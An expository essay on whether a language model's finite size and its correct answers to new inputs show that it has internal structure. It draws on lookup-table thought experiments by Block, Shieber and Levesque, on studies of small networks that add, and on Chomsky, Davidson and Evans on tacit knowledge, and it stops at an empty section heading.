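# Compression and unbounded generalization as grounds for inferring internal structure in language models

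## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The trained network is a file of fixed size, and people ask it far more different questions than a file of that size could store answers to. Many of its answers are right. Some philosophers and machine learning researchers infer that the network must contain internal structure, meaning states or steps that it reuses across many inputs and that correspond to regularities in the task. If this inference from behaviour and size is sound, one can learn something about how a model works without inspecting its insides.

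The rival hypothesis is that the model is a lookup table, which stores pairs of inputs and outputs and retrieves answers without computing them. Millière and Buckner (2024) adopt this as their null hypothesis in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. They call it "Blockhead" after the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply. They take the hypothesis seriously because neural networks are very good at storing information, but they eventually reject it.

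### Language models in brief

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. According to Millière and Buckner, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", while GPT-3's treats 940 as one token but splits 941 into 9 and 41, which helps to explain why such models can make mistakes in long sums. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each item in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) gives the example of "The cat sat on the", after which "mat" and "aardvark" each get some probability. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

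The probabilities depend on the weights, a long list of numbers that stay the same from one question to the next. During training, the model predicts the next token of some existing text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. The weights contain what the model has stored, and any internal structure would show up in how the activations behave.

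A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, so n bits distinguish 2^n cases. Counting in bits lets us compare the size of a network with that of a table. The largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion weights, which occupy about 1.1 × 10^12 bits at 16 bits each.

A network memorizes when it stores information about particular training examples beyond what general regularities would predict. It generalizes when it performs correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. The same network can do both. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned the labels of millions of randomly labelled items. No rule connected the items to their labels, so the networks could only memorize them. Good performance on the training data is therefore not evidence of generalization.

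### Adding two ten-digit numbers

Each number runs from 0 to 9,999,999,999, so a table of sums needs 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^20 entries, one for each ordered pair. The sums take about 20 billion different values, so each entry needs 35 bits. The full table takes 3.5 × 10^21 bits, roughly 440 exabytes, or half that if a + b and b + a share an entry. The largest Llama 2 model is about three billion times too small to hold the full table.

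A child with pencil and paper needs much less information. She works from right to left, one column at a time. The result in each column depends only on the two digits and whether there is a carry from the previous column, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. To add 4,785,206,917 and 1,630,894,385, she adds 7 and 5 with no carry, writes 2 and carries 1. Then 1 and 8 with the carry make 10, so she writes 0 and carries 1. Then 9 and 3 with the carry make 13, and so on to the left. A table of the 200 cases takes 1,000 bits at five bits per entry, and she also needs a short rule for moving to the next column.

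The two methods also differ in how much their tables grow as the numbers get longer. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) gives 10 billion questions and 200,000 possible answers for five-digit numbers. Going from five digits to ten multiplies the size of the full table by 10 billion. The child's digit table stays at 200 entries, even for hundred-digit numbers.

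Real networks can be nearly this compact. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest, AdderBoard, for the smallest transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) that adds two ten-digit numbers. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 weights and the smallest with weights set by hand had 10, and both scored 100% on a test of about 10,000 pairs. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, has since reported a network with 5 weights that got all 10,010 test sums right. The contest does not count fixed position codes, and the designers of the hand-set entries built some knowledge of addition into the architecture, for instance through a position code with a period of 19 that lines up matching digits. Still, even at 64 bits each, 62 weights take up fewer than 4,000 bits, compared with 3.5 × 10^21 for the table.

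### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The system answers correctly over a very large range of inputs.
2. Its storage is finite and of known size.
3. The inputs were not in its training data.
4. So something much shorter than a table of the answers computes them.
5. Something that short can be right over such a range only by exploiting regularities of the domain.
6. So the system has internal structure.

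Goldstein and Levinstein apply a version of the argument to a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. The model's moves were nearly always legal, and the game has far too many possible positions for the model to have memorized them all. Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, and any of them can be false for a particular model and task.

When a claim of correctness covers 10^20 sums, nobody checks them all. A test of 10,000 random pairs without a mistake supports an error rate below about 0.03%, which could still mean 3 × 10^16 wrong answers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, show how hard it is to do better. They trained 150 transformers at each of three sizes (8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit) to judge whether a proposed binary sum was correct. Every network passed checks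 on thousands of pairs without an error, but 1 of the 8-bit networks, 10 of the 10-bit ones and 44 of the 12-bit ones still made mistakes on pairs held back from training. The ten faulty 10-bit networks all failed on different inputs. A tester sampling at random would need 3,010,601 of the roughly 3.1 million held-out examples to have a 95% chance of catching all ten.

They also prove that, for any function a certain idealized kind of transformer can compute, a slightly larger transformer can compute many near-copies, each of which differs from the original only on inputs that contain one particular pattern. A single test example rules out at most one of these copies, and the number of patterns grows exponentially with input length. Testing alone therefore cannot establish in general that a network computes exactly the intended function, although training may in practice avoid most of the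 near-copies.

A lookup table that was correct for 99.97% of pairs would be hardly any smaller than a complete one, so errors this rare don't make a lookup table a more plausible explanation. The argument still holds if "correctly" means "nearly always correctly", but the errors weaken any claim that the network runs an exact procedure.

The premise about storage is the easiest to check if a model's developer has published the weights. For many commercial models, the developer hasn't disclosed even how many weights there are. The nominal size of the weights is also only an upper limit on how much they can store, and the number of bits a weight can hold in practice has to be measured.

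It is easy to establish that test inputs are new when the task is addition. If a model had seen a billion ten-digit sums in training, the probability that a random test pair was among them would be one in 10^11. Novelty is harder to establish for questions in ordinary language, because they are not random and many of them, or close variants, are somewhere on the web. The model is too small to hold a complete table of answers, but a trillion bits could easily hold a partial table of the few million questions that a set of tests is likely to contain. Only the novelty of the test inputs rules out a partial table. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12.

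We can show by counting that a small system must exploit regularities to reproduce a large table. A system with N bits of storage has at most 2^N settings and so at most 2^N different behaviours. There are 2^(3.5 × 10^21) ways to fill the addition table with 35-bit entries, and 4,000 bits of weights can reproduce at most 2^4,000 of them, a vanishing fraction. Addition is among the reproducible ones because its entries depend on one another. Description length, the number of bits needed to state a model plus the data encoded with its help, makes this idea exact. However, a domain may be full of regularities that a given network cannot use. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 on a proof by the researcher Binghui Peng and his team that a one-layer transformer with fewer parameters than the size of the domain cannot solve a certain compositional task. In such a case the small network gets the answers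 wrong, so the argument does not apply to it.

The step to internal structure is where most of the disagreement lies, because "structure" can mean very little or a great deal.

### Unbounded and very many

A language model has finitely many possible inputs, although writers on this subject often describe them as unbounded or even infinite. Yetman quotes an influential 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, according to which a model without real competence would have to memorize "infinitely many stimulus-response pairs", which is false if taken literally. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K has about T^K possible inputs. For GPT-3, it compares 5 × 10^11 training tokens with some 10^9632 possible transitions from an input to a next token.

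Most of those inputs are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests counting only sensible text. After the first token, it replaces T with b, the much smaller number of words that can reasonably follow at each point, which gives about T × b^(K−1) inputs. Even if b were 10, GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would allow about 5 × 10^2051 inputs.

So the number is enormous but finite. As Yetman notes, a lookup table can realize any finite function, so no finite record of behaviour rules out a table in principle. The table is ruled out because it would be too large to fit in the model, so the argument has to rest on comparing the sizes of the table and the model, both of which are finite. "Unbounded" properly describes a rule such as the school method, which works for numbers of any length even if the person or machine applying it lacks the paper to do so.

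### Four conclusions

People who accept the argument do not always draw the same conclusion from it. Four are in circulation, in rising strength:

1. The system is not a lookup table.
2. It reuses computation across inputs.
3. Its states track variables of the domain.
4. It runs one particular compact algorithm.

For a network that adds, the weakest claim is that it does not retrieve stored sums. Reuse means that the same weights serve many pairs of numbers. Tracking a variable means, for example, that some activation indicates whether a carry is coming into the column. The strongest claim would be that the network follows the method taught in school, adding column by column from the right.

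Each claim in the list implies the ones above it but none of those below. Evidence that rules out a table therefore supports every other explanation equally. The comparison of sizes also shows reuse in a weak sense, because a system with far fewer bits than it has correct answers must use the same bits for more than one input, but on its own it doesn't support any stronger claim.

Reuse does not require tracking the domain, as Yetman's example of a translation program shows. The program groups English words by the pairs of letters in them. It has stored "kitten" with the French *chaton*. Given the new word "kitty", it correctly outputs *chaton* because "kitten" is the closest match in letter pairs. This is a kind of generalization, and Yetman counts the program's groupings as representations, but they represent spelling, so the program would also translate "kite" as *chaton*.

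A state that tracks the carry also doesn't establish which algorithm the network is running. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* analyzed a one-layer network that adds, and found that it handled the digits in separate parallel streams and used different procedures for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. A child gets the same sums by using one procedure for every digit.

A network might also run a procedure that only approximates addition. Suppose it computed each digit from its own column and the three columns to the right, ignoring carries from further away. It would go wrong only where a carry has to pass through three or more columns that each add up to nine, which happens in about 0.3% of random ten-digit pairs. Such a network would clear AdderBoard's pass mark of 99% but get 9,999,999,999 + 1 wrong. Although it would hold no table, reuse its computations and handle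 most carries correctly, it would still be running a heuristic, a rule that gives right answers on a limited class of inputs without following the general procedure.

Yetman believes that language models have representations, but he argues that no behaviour by itself shows whether a system has them. He gives the example of a driver, Maha, who leaves work, collects her children from school by a route she has never taken, and arrives home. She may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. We can't tell which from her arrival. If she had failed to arrive, we couldn't conclude that she had no map either, since roadworks can stop someone with a perfect map. Yetman still thinks that success on truly new inputs makes it very implausible that a model is using a lookup table.

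The conclusions also apply to a model one task at a time. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) rank the mechanisms found in language models, from memorized fragments and word-sequence statistics, through heuristics, internal features and a tracked state of the world, up to compact circuits. All of these can coexist in one network. A model might recite a memorized poem and add numbers with a compact procedure in the same reply, so the question of whether "the model" is a lookup table is usually too coarse.

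Whether a system with such structure understands anything is a separate question. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) distinguish competence, a property of behaviour, from understanding, which concerns how a mind is organized. They also deny that compression, which means describing data more briefly, is enough for understanding. Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws, but a stenographer could have shortened the same records in shorthand without understanding the planets any better than Brahe did.

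## Thought experiments about lookup tables and their size

Philosophers argued about lookup tables in connection with the Turing test long before large language models existed. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must say which is which. If a machine could pass by looking up every reply, passing would be poor evidence that it thinks. The computer scientists Stuart Shieber and Hector Levesque answered that no such table could exist. People who argue from the size of a language model's weights make much the same argument.

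### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against a behaviourist definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block considers all the strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has finitely many words. He imagines a large team of programmers picking out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might write down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

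The machine stores this list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. In another version, the programmers avoid storing the same openings repeatedly by arranging the conversations as a tree, with a single reply to each thing the judge could say at each point.

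The machine meets the behaviourist's definition, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is intelligent. Block thinks the machine would be just as unintelligent even if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy. He thinks it lacks a certain richness of processing, though he admits that he can't say much about what that richness consists of.

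He concludes that two systems could behave exactly alike, and would still do so if the judge said something else, although only one of them is intelligent. The difference would lie in how they process information. This seems to be a problem for anyone who hopes to infer mechanism from behaviour, because if a table and a thinker can give all the same replies, we can't tell from the replies alone which one we are talking to.

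Block raised the problem of size himself. He started from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences, and assumed that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives 10^1500 strings. The tree is smaller because only the judge's sentences create new branches, but it would still need about 10^750 replies.

### A table the size of the universe

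Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that a machine that answers from a lookup table is conceivable, and asks how long a conversation a real one could keep up. A judge hears only a sample of the machine's replies, and a sample is easy to store. But suppose the judge picks k lines of questioning at random, and the machine responds sensibly to at least 75% of them. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible lines would do this well with a probability below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for k = 100 and 1 in 10^27 for k = 1,000. So a table that passes must almost certainly cover at least half of the possible conversations, and needing only half hardly changes how long a conversation the machine could keep up.

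He then limits storage to one bit for every cube whose side is the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres, because storing information more finely would take enough energy to create a black hole. This gives 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected us has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200.

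English carries about one bit of information per character, since most letters are fairly predictable from the ones before. There are therefore about 2^n plausible English texts of n characters. A table that stores one bit for each text would reach a capacity limit of 10^200 bits when the texts are about 670 characters, or 140 words, long. At 200 words per minute, a text of that length takes less than a minute to say.

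The estimate depends little on how many bits the universe can hold, because at this rate of speech each extra second multiplies the size of the required table by about 100,000. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would rise only to about four minutes.

In a later paper, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, took account of the time that signals need to travel. A table that fills the universe is useless in conversation, because an entry on the far side would take billions of years to arrive. His formula for the longest test is

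t = log₂(α r³) / β

where r is the radius of the store in light-seconds, α is the number of bits that fit into a sphere with a radius of one light-second, and β is the rate at which speech delivers information, 16.7 bits per second. If r is the radius of the universe, t comes to 36.6 seconds. But a signal can cross only 36.6 light-seconds in that time, so he puts the smaller radius into the formula and gets 27.2 seconds. After two more rounds the answer settles at 27.1.

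| What the table may use | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, one bit per Planck-length cube | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, but only as far as a signal can travel during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| As above, with information limited by surface area instead of volume, as work on quantum gravity suggests | 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, holding a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

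In a blog post about the paper, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds" and says that he assumes only the laws of physics. Of these results, only the 5.6 seconds is that short, and it depends on an assumption about engineering. The limits from physics alone are nearer to 20 or 30 seconds. All of these limits are far below the five minutes of questioning that Turing had in mind.

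Some of the other assumptions are questionable. People open conversations with strangers in predictable ways, so the first few sentences probably carry less than one bit per character. If the machine does half the talking, the tree needs no extra branches for the machine's words, so the conversation could last about twice as long. Neither correction brings the length close to an hour. A more serious worry is that a machine, unlike Block's, might group many different remarks together and give them all the same reply.

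The same formula applies to language models. The largest Llama 2 model holds at most 1.1 × 10^12 bits, or about 2^40. A complete table of that size would cover only 40 characters of text, which is eight words or 2.4 seconds of speech. People routinely give such models prompts of several hundred words.

### The room that adds

The philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a book of instructions for answering messages in Chinese. People outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. Some critics objected that he and the book together understand Chinese, and Searle replied that he could memorize the book and still understand nothing. Levesque argues in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) that this depends on the book, since some books would teach him Chinese. Nobody knows what an adequate book for Chinese would contain, so Levesque changes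 the task to addition, which we do understand. The person in his room can't add, but she has to return the sum of a list of twenty ten-digit numbers.

Book A, in Levesque's thought experiment, is a lookup table for adding twenty ten-digit numbers. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, and each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number. This continues for twenty levels, and each entry at the last level gives a sum. Levesque agrees that someone who memorized Book A would produce correct sums without adding. But the book needs 10^200 entries. He puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to hold 10^100 entries.

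A smaller table doesn't help much. The order of the numbers doesn't affect the sum, so she could sort them first, but this shrinks the table only by a factor of about 2 × 10^18. Levesque judged that engineers at the time could build a table of at most 10^20 entries, which would have a one in 10^180 chance of containing a random list.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It adapts the school method of addition to twenty numbers, with a 10 × 10 table for adding two single digits. The reader keeps a running total for each column, writes down its last digit and carries the other two digits to the next column. Levesque argues that someone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if she has never heard of arithmetic.

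Levesque also describes two hybrids. Book D handles two columns at a time with a 100 × 100 table. Book C uses a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, and the person using it adds each number on the list to a running total. Levesque counts both as addition, the first in base 100 and the second in base 10^10. A system with a big memorized table can therefore still be adding, as long as it combines the entries to get answers it has not stored. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would give the answer in one step, and he would not call that adding, because the method does not show how to add longer lists. A language model could likewise have memorized the sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers and still compute the sums of longer numbers.

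Levesque then says he thinks no other trick could produce the sums without addition. If she can't look up the answer, she has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, and he would call any general procedure of this kind addition, however strange it was. His example is a method for multiplying n-digit numbers, discovered in 1962, that is still multiplication even though it looks nothing like the school method and takes on the order of n^1.585 operations instead of n².

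This is plausible, but he doesn't prove it, and because he uses "addition" so broadly, we can't tell from his argument which procedure she is following. For example, she could divide each number by each of the eleven primes from 2 to 31, add up the remainders separately for each prime, and work out the sum from the eleven results. The product of these primes is 200,560,490,130, slightly more than the largest possible sum, so the remainders always determine the answer. This method would also fit in a pamphlet, but it involves no carrying between columns until the last step.

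The argument is weakest where it moves from sums back to Chinese. Levesque asks why anyone should expect a whole conversation to be easier to fake than a sum. One reason is that a sum has a single right answer, which depends on every digit of every number, while a remark in conversation has many acceptable replies, some of which fit almost any remark. Block pointed out that real people get bored, misread sentences and lose track of the conversation. He suggested that a fairly small tree combined with some conversational tricks might match them. The impossibility of a complete table doesn't rule out such a machine.

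### Possible in principle

Block's main answer to the objection from size is that his machine doesn't have to exist. He was attacking a definition, and a counterexample can refute a definition even if nobody could ever build it. Someone posting online as NedBlock (2010), presumably Block himself, agreed that the machine is impossible but said this doesn't matter because the point is conceptual. In the 1981 paper, Block also suggests that physics might permit the machine, since its tapes could fit inside a human head if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that the surface-area limit on information holds however finely matter divides.

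Block's answer succeeds as a point about the definition of intelligence, and Shieber agrees. It has little bearing on language models, because the question there is whether a particular network of known size actually works by lookup, and that network cannot contain a table that could exist only in a universe with different physics.

*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes a proposal that David Dowe and Alan Hájek made in 1997 and 1998 to repair the definition. They require a machine to be of reasonable size as well as to pass the test, so that it has to compress information about the world. Block's table would fail the size requirement. Shieber considers a similar requirement, that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

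Block had already heard a version of this argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and replied that anyone who makes it concedes his main point, since a limit on storage is a condition on a system's internal workings. He added that if an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth altogether, humans may not qualify, because our brains may only postpone it for long enough to get by. If postponing it is enough, a table might qualify too.

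Shieber's calculation removes most of the second worry, since a table would become impossibly large within about a minute of conversation. He also answers the first reply. Compactness is an internal property, but a judge can test for it from outside by continuing the conversation past the length a table could handle. Behaviour then reveals something about mechanism, provided that we also know a limit on the machine's size.

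Knowing that a mechanism is compact doesn't tell us what kind of mechanism it is. Block imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every elementary particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so a year's conversation may need no more machinery than an hour's. He suspects that this machine isn't intelligent either. Whether or not he is right, it has an enormous amount of internal structure. But its states track particles, so it would be a mistake to expect states for people, places or topics.

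McDermott doubts that the line between trivial and nontrivial mechanisms is easy to draw, and he thinks people dismiss the lookup table too quickly. Suppose cognitive science produces a program that models a human mind, such as Aunt Bertha's. An automatic procedure could turn the program into a table, much as a programmer can speed up a slow calculation by working out all the answers in advance. McDermott regards the table as an optimized version of the program and argues that we should grant it any mental states we would grant the program. The table would even have to reproduce the program's pauses, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

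McDermott may be right about the mental states, but the argument from size only requires the table to be too big, not unintelligent. His table also lacks internal structure. The program's regularities went into making the entries, but the finished table doesn't use them. Changing one entry changes only one reply, whereas one wrong entry in the child's table of 200 digit cases would make about one in twenty ten-digit sums wrong.

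### Approximate retrieval, search and habits

A language model might work by finding the stored item most like the prompt and adapting it. This is more plausible than storing a separate entry for every prompt, which few people think models do. Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web suggests something similar. Yetman discusses this kind of approximate lookup as "fuzzy hash tables". A hash table uses each key to calculate where to find its entry. An ordinary one scatters similar keys, so a key with one wrong letter finds nothing, whereas a fuzzy one sends similar keys to the same place. For example, Yetman describes a translation program that answers "kitty" with the French word it has stored for "kitten".

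Yetman objects that ordinary tables can't respond to new inputs. Fuzzy tables can, and they can also be small, so neither this objection nor the argument from size applies to them. But a fuzzy table needs some way of grouping similar inputs, such as the translation program's groupings by spelling. Anyone who calls a language model a fuzzy hash table therefore accepts that it has some internal structure. The remaining disagreement is about whether the groupings follow spelling, word order, meaning or something else.

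How well a fuzzy lookup table performs depends on how exact the answers have to be. Suppose a table stored the sums of a million pairs of ten-digit numbers, spaced evenly on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. For a new pair, the sum stored for the nearest pair would be wrong by up to ten million, so the first two or three digits would usually be right, but the last six would be right only by luck. To get every digit right, the table would have to group pairs by their exact sum, which would require adding the numbers to find the entry. Approximate retrieval could work much better in conversation, where a roughly suitable answer is often good enough.

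In Yetman's example of Maha's drive, the two alternatives to a map are trying every road and habitually turning right. The argument from size does not rule these out either, because neither needs a large memory.

Brute search, such as trying every road, uses time where a table uses storage. Someone who could only count could add 4,785,206,917 and 1,630,894,385 by starting at the first number and counting up 1,630,894,385 times. The instructions fit on one line and always give the right answer. The number of weights in a language model doesn't rule out this method, but the model can't carry it out within a single step because it performs a limited amount of computation for each token.

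Maha's habit of turning right is a heuristic, and Block describes a conversational equivalent. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" prompted a question about the user's father. It had a response to any sentence with "father" in it, including sentences that nobody had written before. The program did well in short conversations, but people trying to find its limits were rarely fooled for long.

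Weizenbaum's program shows how little we can infer from size alone. It applies the same few rules to countless inputs instead of looking up conversations in a table, but it doesn't keep track of who is afraid of whom. So the argument from size, where its premises hold, establishes the first of the four conclusions, that the system is not a lookup table. It establishes the second, reuse of computation, only in a weak sense that even a list of key words satisfies.

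Tasks with exact answers lend some support to the third conclusion, that the system's states track variables of the domain. A small procedure for adding twenty numbers has to store whatever the sum depends on. In Book B this is a running total with a carry, in the method with primes it is eleven remainders, and for someone counting it is the number reached so far. All three procedures are small and give the same sums, so the fourth conclusion, that the system runs one particular algorithm, needs other evidence, such as that from inspecting the network's internal states.

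## From unlimited competence to reusable parts

Linguists and philosophers have drawn a similar conclusion about people since the 1950s. Speakers understand sentences they have never heard before, so their minds must contain reusable parts, such as word meanings and rules for combining them. They base this argument on what a person can learn in a lifetime, because nobody knows how many bits a brain can store.

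The inference from unlimited competence to reusable parts relies on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) distinguish between compositionality as a claim about a language and as a claim about what speakers do when they work out a meaning. Only the second claim concerns what is inside a speaker, because someone who had memorized a phrasebook would be speaking a compositional language without combining the meanings of its parts.

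### Chomsky and Davidson on finite means

A speaker who understands "Anna sang and Ben danced" can add "and Carl left", then another clause, and so on. Noam Chomsky argued that this ability has no limit except those of memory, attention and lifespan. As Russin and colleagues present it, his inference runs as follows:

1. Speakers can understand and produce an unlimited number of new sentences.
2. They have finite brains and have heard finitely many sentences.
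3. The best explanation is that they have internalized a finite stock of words and rules for combining them.
4. So they have internalized such a system.

An inference to the best explanation depends on the alternatives. The main alternative at the time was behaviourism, which explained speech by learned associations between stimuli and responses, and so had trouble with sentences the speaker had never encountered.

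No one has observed what the first premise describes. Chomsky calls a speaker's knowledge of her language her competence, and what she does with it on a particular occasion her performance. (Queloz and Beckmann use "competence" for a property of behaviour.) "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" follows the rules of English, but most people get lost when they hear it. With pencil and paper they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse escaped. Chomsky would blame their memory, not their knowledge of English. Only competence in his sense is unlimited, and we have to infer it from performance, which is always limited.

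In 1965 the philosopher Donald Davidson gave an argument about learning, which Pagin (2019), in *Compositionality in Davidson’s Early Work*, quotes and examines. On the usual reading it has these steps:

1. A natural language has infinitely many sentences with different meanings.
2. Each new word or rule takes some time to learn, people die, and nobody suddenly begins to understand sentences without any rule.
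3. So nobody could learn a language with infinitely many primitives, meaning expressions that a learner has to master one by one.
4. People do learn natural languages.
5. So the meaning of every sentence must follow from a finite number of primitives and rules.

Davidson used this as a test for theories of meaning. One theory of quotation, for example, treats every quoted expression as a name without internal structure. Since people can quote anything, a learner would have to learn an endless list of new names.

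Pagin objects that Davidson cannot simply assume the first premise. Infinitely many sentences would not be enough either, because if every sentence with an even number of letters meant one thing and every other sentence meant another, a child could quickly learn the whole language. Pagin also mentions Richard Grandy's suggestion that a huge finite number might serve as well as infinity. Block's estimate of 10^15 sensible twenty-word sentences is large enough. Someone who learned one sentence per second for 80 years would learn 2.5 billion, so learning them all would take about 400,000 lifetimes.

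The same comparison works for language models, even though they are trained on far more text than people read. Millière and Buckner report that the largest Llama 2 model was trained on 2 trillion tokens. That amounts to at most 10^11 twenty-word sentences, or one ten-thousandth of Block's total.

Even with this repair, the argument shows only that speakers have some finite method for working out meanings. Pagin points out that such a method need not be compositional. Under strict compositionality, replacing a word with a synonym never changes the meaning of the whole. But "'Lawyer' has six letters" is true, and replacing "lawyer" with "attorney" makes it false. A speaker can follow a simple rule for such sentences, but the rule has to depend on the word itself as well as its meaning. *Davidson on learnable languages* (*Mind*, 1978) makes a broader objection, arguing that Davidson hasn't shown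 that we need a theory built from finitely many primitives to explain language learning.

Pagin thinks the usual reading of Davidson is wrong. In his view, Davidson assumed that languages are compositional and argued only that a theory of meaning should show this. If so, the 1965 paper wasn't meant to establish anything about what happens in a speaker's head. A finite theory might describe what a speaker understands without being what she uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares her to a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit complicated equations that she doesn't need to know.

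### Ten names and ten predicates

In 1970, W. V. O. Quine objected to Chomsky that many different sets of rules can fit a speaker's behaviour equally well, and asked what could make one set the right one when the speaker can't tell us which she follows. Even where the Myhill-Nerode theorem gives the minimum number of states that a machine with a given behaviour could have, the machine may have more.

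Gareth Evans answered in 1981 with a miniature language, which *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) describes in detail. It has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Each sentence combines one predicate with one name, so there are 100 sentences. For example, "Fa" means that John is bald.

One speaker might know the language as a list of 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another might have 21 axioms: ten for whom each name refers to, ten for what each predicate applies to, and one for the rule that a sentence is true if the predicate applies to the person named. Both speakers understand every sentence in the same way. We can't tell them apart using the argument from size, because anyone could memorize 100 sentences. With 1,000 names and 1,000 predicates, the first speaker would need a million axioms and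 the second 2,001.

Evans thought that the two speakers differ in what causes their responses. The speaker with the list has 100 separate internal states. The other has 20, one for each word. Two of them together produce her response to any sentence, and each takes part in her responses to ten sentences. Evans calls this tacit knowledge, but he doesn't think she believes the axioms. Wright explains this with Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food that has made it sick. The rat can only avoid the food, while a person who believes it is poisonous can also warn her family or take small doses to build up resistance. Tacit knowledge of a word is like the rat's disposition because it can be used only to deal with sentences that contain the word.

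Nobody can see these states, but they affect how speakers learn and forget. Suppose both speakers hear a new name, z, in the sentence "Fz" and find out what the sentence means. The speaker with 21 axioms can now also understand "Gz" and "Hz", while the speaker with the list has learned only "Fz". If an injury destroys the state for "a", the first speaker loses all ten sentences containing "a". If the speaker with the list lost ten sentences at random, the chance that they would all share a word would be about one in 870 billion.

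Wright notices that Evans asks for 20 states although the theory has 21 axioms. Another version of the theory has exactly 20, because it builds the combining rule into the axioms for the predicates. Under its axiom for F, "F" followed by a name is true if the person named is bald. Martin Davies took up this version in a 1987 paper on whether this 5% difference can matter.

| | 100 sentence axioms | 20 word axioms and a combining rule | 20 word axioms with combining built in |
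|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences understood after hearing a new name once | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Sentences lost with one word's axiom | No such axiom | 10 | 10 |
| Axioms to change if "a" comes to name someone else | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Axioms to change if putting a name and a predicate together comes to mean "used to be" | 100 | 1 | 10 |

Learning and loss separate the list from the other two theories, but only the last row separates those two from each other. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on this debate, Davies proposed revision as a further test partly because patterns of loss can mislead. He imagined a speaker who does have the list, stored in a 10 × 10 grid of memory cells that need two nutrients, one supplied along the rows and the other along the columns. If the supply to one row fails, she loses all the sentences with one name, just as if she had lost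 a word. But that pattern comes from the supply lines. The cells still store each sentence separately, so when "a" comes to name someone else, she has to correct ten entries.

The blog post questions whether revision solves the problem, since a similar trick might imitate revision too. For example, some mechanism might copy any correction along a row without carrying any information about names. But a mechanism that copied the right change into the right place for every kind of correction would be hard to distinguish from a state for the name, so the tests still narrow the possibilities.

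Wright raises a different objection. Even if the evidence shows that a single state is involved whenever the speaker understands a sentence with "a" in it, we could keep the list of 100 meanings and add that ten of them share a cause. We would not have to say that the shared state concerns John. In terms of the four conclusions, patterns of learning and loss are good evidence that a system reuses computation across inputs, but we need a further argument to show that the reused states track variables of the domain.

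### Systematicity and the connectionist replies

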